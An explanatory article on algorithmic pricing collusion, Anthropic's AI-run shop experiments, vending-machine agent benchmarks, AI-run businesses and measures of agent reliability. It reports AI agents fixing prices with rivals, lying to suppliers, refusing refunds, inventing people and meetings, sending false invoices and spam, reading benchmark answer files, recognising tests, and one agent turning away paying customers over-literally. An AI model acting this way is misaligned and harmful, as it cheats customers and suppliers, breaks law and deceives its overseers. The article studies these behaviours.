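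The federal settlement did not end every case. North Carolina's attorney general told WSOC-TV that the state's claims were continuing. Several states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal had made their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a court also approved settlements of nearly $360 million in class actions brought by tenants. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, according to the official site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

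### Harm without shared data

The institute also argues that the judgment focuses too much on data. Suppose RealPage recommended an arbitrary 20 per cent increase to every landlord in a city. Each would know that its competitors had probably received the same advice, and could raise rents by 10 per cent with little fear of losing tenants, even though no private information had been shared. The judgment makes such recommendations easier to refuse, but it doesn't limit how high they can be or require the monitor to track rents.

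In this example, landlords still share a vendor. Experiments with pricing programs suggest that even a common vendor may be unnecessary.

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the best-known study of this kind in 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated two firms that sold similar products and set prices with separate programs. Both programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices both firms had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 combinations of previous prices and 3,375 estimates in the table. Each program usually picked the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried one at random, and updated its table after seeing its profit.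 It had no description of the market and could not communicate with the other program.

Each product cost 1 to make. Competing firms would have charged about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged about 1.92. The economists measured profits on a scale from 0 per cent (competitive profit) to 100 per cent (the single owner's profit). The programs averaged 70 to 90 per cent across a wide range of settings for the learning method. The figure was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

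To find out why prices stayed high, the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the old price. The first program lost more from the cut than it gained. Human cartels use the same threat of retaliation to keep prices high, but nobody had programmed these programs to retaliate.

In one of the main experiments, the programs took about 850,000 periods on average to settle down. A shop that changed its prices daily would need more than 2,300 years to go through that many. Firms could train programs in simulation first, but the programs would then face rivals trained elsewhere. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much closer to the competitive level when a program also used basic economics to estimate what it would have earned at prices it hadn't tried. The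 experiments are good evidence that independent programs can learn to keep prices high, but weak evidence about how often they do.

German petrol stations provide some evidence from a real market. They have to report every price change to a public database, so anyone can see their prices within minutes. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used this database to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how large those changes were, and how quickly it responded to rivals.

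Stations that seemed to have adopted the software raised their profit margins by about 9 per cent on average if they had a competitor nearby, and not at all if they had none. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted, but rose by 28 per cent if both did, according to the 2020 version of the study. The increase took about a year to appear.

Better demand forecasting would also have helped isolated stations, so the comparison suggests weaker competition. The delay is consistent with programs slowly learning not to undercut each other. The study does not establish whether two stations in an area bought from the same vendor, so it is less clear that the programs learned independently. But the stations did not need one another's private records, because prices were already public, and the RealPage judgment does not restrict the use of public data.

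Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents into a market like Calvano's. Every period, each agent received past prices, its own sales and its earlier notes, then chose a price. One set of instructions stressed long-run profit, another added that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, and neither mentioned cooperation. Within 300 periods, both sets produced prices above the competitive level. The set that stressed long-run profit produced higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's. The researchers attributed the high prices partly to the agents' concern about starting a price war. A deployer who wrote either set of instructions would probably have considered them harmless.

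These agents only posted prices and couldn't negotiate or message each other. In 2025, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues simulated an auction market with language models as sellers and found that letting the sellers talk to each other made collusion more likely, though the size of the effect varied between models. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, described a more blatant case in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was running a simulated vending-machine business, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It wrote to its three competitors and persuaded them to charge common prices, including $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

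*Institutional AI* (2026) tested ways to prevent collusion in simulated markets where agents chose how much to produce, with 90 runs for each set of rules. Without a ban, half the runs ended in severe collusion. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement. An outside system cut the share to 5.6 per cent by watching for signs of coordination, recording them in a log that nobody could alter and imposing penalties. This result comes from a simulation whose designers controlled every participant, which no firm or regulator does in a real market.

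Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers price-fixing, requires an agreement. Claude's messages to its competitors would look like an agreement if people had sent them. The law applies much less clearly to two Q-learning programs that never communicate, although customers pay the same high price.

### Auditing prices for regret

A regulator could test for the high price itself instead of looking for an agreement. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed a test based on regret, the extra profit a firm would have made by charging a different price with everything else, including its rivals' prices, unchanged.

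Suppose a kettle costs a shop $6, and the shop sells 50 a day at $10. Its daily profit is 50 × $4, or $200. At $9 it would sell 80 and make 80 × $3, or $240. Its regret is therefore $40 a day.

A competing shop would cut the price and collect the $40. If a shop's software stays at $10 month after month, it may have learned that a cut would provoke the shop's rival, or it may simply be bad software, so high regret does not prove collusion. The proposal instead treats a firm as plausibly not colluding if its regret shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, because such a firm responds to the market as a good competitor would.

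The auditor needs the prices, the sales and some evidence of what would have happened at other prices, but doesn't need to read the program. The shop can provide that evidence if its software occasionally tries other prices. The 2024 version of the test required the software to have some chance of charging every possible price. Hartline, Chang Wang and Zhang relaxed this requirement in 2025 by having the auditor assume the highest regret consistent with the records, so a firm doesn't benefit from gaps in its data. The test also calculates regret separately for the days at each price, so good decisions on the $8 days can't offset the $40 a day lost at $10.

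Firms can cheat by overstating their costs. If the shop claims that a kettle costs $8, its profit appears to be $100 at $10 and only $80 at $9, so its regret disappears. Any claimed cost above about $7.33 would have the same effect. The 2025 paper suggests that regulators limit claimed costs to a reasonable range for the industry, which is easier for products like kettles, whose costs appear on invoices, than for products whose costs are mostly overheads. Tests that examine one firm's prices at a time can also miss coordination between firms.

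The audit would be difficult for rented flats. A building may let only a few dozen one-bedroom flats in a year, each slightly different, while a shop may sell thousands of identical kettles. The price of each flat also affects what the landlord can let later. An auditor would need to combine data from many buildings to get a reliable estimate. The Justice Department could use evidence about outcomes, because it can reopen the RealPage case within five years if it decides that the judgment has failed to repair the harm.

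### State laws on pricing algorithms

San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis had moved to bar landlords from using such software by the time RealPage settled. New York became the first state to do so, with a law that took effect in December 2025. The law covers software that recommends prices using rents or lease dates collected from two or more owners, whether the data are private or public. A separate New York law requires firms to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

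California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It bans using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans pressuring another firm to adopt the algorithm's price. An algorithm is common if two or more firms use it and it draws on competitors' data, including public data. The law also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a case past its early stages.

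Both states' rules on public data therefore go further than the RealPage judgment. But their rules on coordination apply to shared software, so they would not cover separate programs like those in Calvano's experiment.

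## Anthropic's experiment with an AI shopkeeper

Claude Opus 4.6 fixed vending-machine prices with its competitors in a simulation. Almost a year earlier, an older Claude model had run a real shop and made the opposite mistake, giving customers far too good a deal. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes how it put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, the testing company behind the simulation, helped to run the shop.

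### A month of losses in 2025

The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius, instructed it to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published part of the instructions set no minimum margin and no limit on discounts.

Claudius could search the web, change prices, write emails and message its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was longer than the text a language model can process at once. People from Andon Labs stocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

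The shop lost money, but Claudius did some of the work competently. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, started a pre-order service when a customer suggested one, and refused requests for harmful information.

One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out.

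The shop's worst losses came from cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. An employee jokingly asked for one, and others then wanted cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch to be sold for less than it had paid.

Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and others used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount. With that discount, a drink that costs the shop $2 and normally sells for $2.50 would sell for about $1.88, a loss of 12 cents. When an employee asked why it offered the discount, given that about 99 per cent of its customers worked for Anthropic, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would stop issuing codes, but it resumed within days.

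On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. On the morning of 1 April, it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It then used April Fool's Day to explain its behaviour. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, where security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. After that it went back to running the shop.

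Anthropic could not explain what set this off or why it stopped. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had already described similar breakdowns in Andon Labs' first simulated shop. Two models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck in a "meltdown" loop. These failures were not clearly linked to when the model ran out of room for its history, so more memory would probably not have prevented them. Even after several good runs, an owner could not have relied on the next one.

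### Records, procedures and a chief executive

Anthropic reported on a second phase in December, in another article titled *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic moved the shop to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, without training them specially for the job. Claudius got a database of customers, suppliers and orders, and an inventory that always showed what the shop had paid for each item. It could now browse websites, set itself reminders and collect payment before placing an order. It still couldn't pay for anything, so a person had to check every purchase.

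Anthropic also added two agents to work with Claudius. One, Seymour Cash, was chief executive and set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. The other, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise.

Weekly losses became rare, and the business grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. The sums were still small. In one message, Seymour Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000. It gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, but the correct figure is $12,350.80.

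Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares these checks to bureaucracy, where checklists help new staff avoid the organisation's past mistakes. It also considers Clothius a success, partly because a clear division of work let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Clothius even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, which became easier after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver.

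The chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped much less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Pressure to cut one kind of concession can lead to more of another that costs more. To take invented figures, if the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $12 a month, they would have cost $320. Switching to 20 discounts and 30 refunds would have raised the cost to $400.

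Seymour Cash, the shop's AI chief executive, refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. US bank supervisors expect the people who review a model to have expertise, independence and standing, and Seymour Cash had only standing. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning, which Anthropic eventually stopped with firmer instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour Cash.

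All of this is the experimenters' own judgement of a model their company sells. They changed models, tools and instructions over overlapping periods and did not report a comparison between shops that differed in only one feature. Their colleagues had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which would have raised profits regardless of what the agents did.

Those colleagues tricked the agents mostly for fun. To get tougher customers, Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try both versions of the system. The newer version lost more than $1,000 there, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The reporters were hardly typical customers either, since a disaster would give them a good story. Still, the system's profits in Anthropic's offices clearly depended on who its customers were.

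### Skill, eagerness to please and unwritten goals

Anthropic suspects that many of the failures came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. It also blames a lack of suitable tools. A third possibility is that nobody had told the agents everything the owner cared about. What happened after someone corrected a mistake is the best evidence for telling these explanations apart.

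If Claudius lacked skill or information, better tools and newer models should have helped. They did help with prices, as Claudius sold fewer items at a loss once it could see what each had cost. Its failure to accept the Irn-Bru offer also looks like a simple lack of business sense. Accepting would have pleased the customer and made about $85, so neither eagerness to please nor a gap in the instructions explains the failure.

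Claudius could explain the argument against discounts, but it went back to offering them anyway. It remained lenient after a change of model and the arrival of a boss, as one would expect if it had learned the habit in training. But customers nearly always pushed for lower prices, so an agent that gave in to anybody would have behaved the same way. Claudius was easy to persuade on other subjects. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that a staff member called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. Anthropic could have tested the two explanations by having some people argue just as hard for higher prices.

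Other mistakes would have been unacceptable even if the shop had made a profit. An engineer asked for a contract that would fix the price of onions for January. Seymour Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side to pay the other if the market price differed. A 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge against thieves, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

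In both cases the agent backed down as soon as a colleague stated the rule, whereas it had gone back to offering discounts within days. Most human shopkeepers would know that they need permission to hire a guard, even if no contract said so, though few would know the onion law.

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. Cost records can supply missing information, and a written rule or a person to consult can make up for an unstated goal. A habit of giving in to customers is harder to fix with instructions, because customers can argue against those too. Seymour Cash had banned any price with a margin below 50 per cent, so a drink that cost $2 would have had to sell for at least $4 (taking the margin as a share of the price). If the checkout software had enforced that minimum, like a hard block on a trader's order, no message on Slack could have changed it. The blue blazer episode doesn't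 fit any of the three explanations well.

### Stronger models in simulated shops

*Vending-Bench 2*, a newer simulation from Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for one simulated year. The model has no friendly colleagues, its suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and its customers may demand refunds. The instructions tell the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance".

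A fixed habit of pleasing customers would lose money here too, but recent models have been very stingy. Claude Opus 5 paid customers just $8.54 across six runs of a competitive version of the test, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Both the model and the instructions differ from those in Anthropic's office, so it is unclear which explains the change in behavior.

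In the competitive version, called the arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes one game from July 2026. The models were buying drinks for $1.50, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it charged $2.14. Opus 5 sold no water the next day and matched the price. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus 5. Management replied to every report that it might or might not act, and it never did.

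TechRepublic argues that an agent with a hard target and nobody to escalate to may learn that complaints and ethical limits don't affect the outcome. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares newer models. The balances below are averages from runs without competitors, while some of the conduct comes from the arena.

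| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

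Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00 without success. It then told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price.

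The model that earned the most never lied, so stronger models don't always cheat more. Conduct also hasn't improved steadily from one Claude model to the next. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models, though Opus 4.8 still joined some price cartels. It also earned much less than its predecessors and was deceived by dishonest suppliers. In June, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the next model tested bargained deceptively again and made excuses for its behaviour more often than any other model. A deployer therefore can't assume that an updated model will behave like the old one.

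Most owners would reject a price cartel or a policy of ignoring refund requests, because both could bring lawsuits. Bluffing to a supplier about a rival's quote is harder to classify, because some owners would be delighted with it. The agent would then be aligned with its owner at the supplier's expense.

A developer's tests of its own model can miss this sort of conduct. TechFeed reports that Anthropic's release material described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, days before Andon Labs published its account of invented quotes and broken truces. Both findings may be correct, because the tests put the model in different situations.

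One weakness of simulations is that models may recognise them. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending test and recalled details of the paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th. Another model might cheat more freely if it concluded that no real person would be harmed. In either case, the score is less useful to the owner of a real shop than it seems.

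### Real businesses in 2026

Andon Labs had meanwhile expanded its work outside the simulation. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines, all in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with an AI manager and human staff. In August the manager decided to dismiss an employee, as Barmann reported in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026). A month later the shop had few customers and was losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was more favourable about a Stockholm café managed by another agent, but it covered only about two weeks of trading, when a new café can expect curious visitors.

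A different company's test produced the clearest harm to outsiders. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours, and Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 on running the models. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it switched to invoices, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Another agent was asleep for more than 40 hours straight.

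Andon Labs spelled out more of the owner's wishes in its newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
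|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Gemini twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have, while Claude refused to enter a false date. Faisal mentions no spam or invented invoices. The written rules may have helped, although the models and equipment also differed from those in Bottleneck Labs' test.

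Rules can also make an agent too cautious. GPT-6.2 Astra took the delivery deadline so literally that it turned away paying customers. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and ranked first because it lost the least. The owner of a new business might well prefer to lose $203 and gain some customers, but the ranking was based only on profit over 77 hours.

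## Customer-service agents and the measurement of reliability

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers lower fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. Its chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the date the airline issued the ticket. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider a claim once the trip was over.

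Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid full price both ways and applied for a refund of the difference. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused. Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

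A business has to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. Air Canada had not done so, and it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. It also relied on the terms of its contract without giving the tribunal a copy. Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Because Rivers set out every figure, anyone can find the $10 error he made in the airline's favour. The two fares add up to $1,640.36, but he subtracted the discounted price from $1,630.36.

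Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. If it chose from prewritten replies, everyone who asked the same question got the same wrong rule, and an employee could have found the error by comparing one reply with the page it linked to. A language model is harder to check because it writes a new answer each time, so it can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong later. To take reasonable care with a language model, a firm needs to know how often the model will be wrong, and preferably on which questions.

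### Two agents with the same average

Developers usually report an agent's accuracy, which is the share of tasks it completes on average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University argue that a deployer needs to know much more than that. They borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
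- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails or a customer words a request differently.
- Predictability is whether the agent's own confidence shows when it is likely to fail. This is narrower than predictability of behaviour, because a deployer may foresee a failure that the agent doesn't.
- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks its rules, and how little harm results when it does.

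To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and work out the share of runs that succeed. They double that share, subtract one and square the result, then average over all the tasks:

outcome consistency = average of (2 × share of runs that succeed − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

Suppose two airline agents each succeed 80 per cent of the time. The steady agent always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and fails the other 20. The erratic agent has an 80 per cent chance of solving each task, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 in the long run.

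| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks solved at least once in five tries | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Tasks solved five times running | 80% | 33% |

A developer who reported the best of five tries would rank the erratic agent first, but the steady agent is more useful to an airline that knows which 20 tasks the agent fails and can give them to staff. Until the airline identifies those tasks, the steady agent would mislead every customer who asked about one of them, as Air Canada's chatbot may have done. The erratic agent would mislead one in five customers, whatever they asked about.

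With only a few runs, luck makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is. The agent in this example would score about 0.49 on average over five runs. The researchers also had to correct an error in their original formula, which four readers noticed independently. The formula gave zero to any task on which the runs disagreed, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. The researchers explain the correction on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with their latest results.

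Three further measures cover the kinds of action the agent took, the order it took them in, and how much its costs and running time varied between runs.

### A simulated customer-service desk

To repeat a task under identical conditions, researchers need customers who will make the same request many times. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Sierra had a language model play the customer from a set of hidden instructions. In one retail task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will allow only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

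The agent has the shop's written policy and tools for reading and changing its order database. It can't see the customer's instructions, so it has to ask questions. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the only correct outcome. In this task, the agent passes if the return of the water bottle is the only change and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Nobody has to read the conversation, so the test is easy to repeat. However, an agent can pass despite breaking a rule, such as by processing the return before the customer confirms it.

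The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o, then one of the best models, solved about 61 per cent of the retail tasks on a single try, but it had only about a 25 per cent chance of solving a task eight times in a row. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, as with the second agent above, that figure would have been about 2 per cent. The higher actual figure means GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks and inconsistent on others.

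Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used only 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline half, because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. They added GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files, and ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they switched off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. The remaining variation came from sources such as small rounding differences on busy servers.

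The researchers measured robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy. They simulated faults, such as timeouts or server errors, in about one in five tool calls. They also renamed data fields, changed "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and had GPT-4o rewrite the requests as real people might type them, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences.

### Measuring whether an agent knows when it is wrong

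After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100. They scored these ratings in three ways.

Calibration is whether stated confidence matches results, so that an agent that states 80 per cent is right 80 per cent of the time. The researchers group tasks by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, and subtract the result from one:

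calibration = 1 − sum of (group's share of tasks × gap between its success rate and average confidence)

Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The researchers take every possible pair of one success and one failure, and count how often the success had the higher confidence:

discrimination = pairs in which the success had higher confidence ÷ all pairs

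If ties count as half, guessing scores 0.5.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. For each task, the researchers take the difference between the confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and square it. They average the squares and subtract from one, so that higher is better:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

The next table compares three invented agents that each succeed on 80 tasks out of 100. The selective agent reports 90 per cent confidence on 80 tasks and gets 72 of them right. It reports 40 per cent confidence on the other 20 and gets eight right.

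| Agent | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Always states 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Selective | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The agent that always states 80 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but an airline can't use its confidence to decide which conversations to check. If staff took over the selective agent's 20 doubtful conversations, they would catch 12 of its 20 failures, compared with an average of four if they checked 20 conversations at random.

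### Results for 15 models

The Princeton team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and May 2026. The figures below are from the Princeton University tracker as it stood in late November 2026. The last column shows the results for the most accurate agent, which completed 80 per cent of its tasks.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
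| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Similar cost and time | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
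| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The most accurate agent scored 0.85 for outcome consistency over five runs. At 80 per cent accuracy, an agent whose failures were all random would score about 0.49, so most of the top agent's failures must have recurred on the same tasks. The researchers still consider outcome consistency low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways.

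Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but reworded requests caused more trouble. With a robustness score of 0.8, an agent that normally solves 80 out of 100 tasks would solve only 64 when customers worded the requests differently.

Calibration has improved considerably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but discrimination is still poor. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 on discrimination, barely better than guessing. Its Brier score, reported so that higher is better, was 0.81, below the 0.84 it would have earned by stating 80 per cent confidence every time. On the airline tasks, nearly all the models were badly overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that helped even modestly to identify failures. These results rest on very few failures, since an agent that solves 80 per cent of 26 tasks fails only about five.

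Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on the airline tasks. A language model graded each violation as low, medium or high in severity. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate, but on the tracker the average severity was medium or worse for ten of the 15 agents. The team excludes safety from its overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

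Overall reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy over the two years. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The researchers found that agents could open a file containing the GAIA answers, and that some had gone straight to websites hosting copies of the test. They blocked both routes before the final runs.

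### Sixteen correct answers in a row

All 15 models are now at least six months old. A Google study, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested much newer ones. It used questions that people typically answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model has to answer each variant correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers.

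The last column below shows how often each model would pass if it had the same chance of error on every question.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Groups passed | Groups passed if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

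GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by less than seven percentage points on a single try but by more than 29 on groups passed. A firm that compared only single-try accuracy, the usual measure, could easily think the choice between them hardly mattered.

All five models answered questions correctly four times running much more often than they would if their errors were random, so their mistakes are concentrated in particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is the extreme case, answering 97.8 per cent of questions correctly on one try and 97.5 per cent correctly four times running, much like the steady agent. Across all 18 models in the study, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right only sometimes. The Princeton finding that consistency has barely improved may therefore be out of date for the best models, at least on short questions.

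Consistent errors help a deployer only if it can find them, which requires testing more than one version of each question. When one of the 12 best models failed a group of four variants, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. An airline that tested its chatbot with one version of a question about bereavement fares could easily miss the version the chatbot gets wrong.

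Reliability also depends on a model's settings. With GPT-6.2 Astra at its lowest reasoning effort, single-try accuracy fell by three percentage points, to 94.9 per cent, but the share of groups passed fell by 18 points, to 74.3 per cent. A firm that lowered the effort to save money might get many more inconsistent answers with little change in its accuracy figures.

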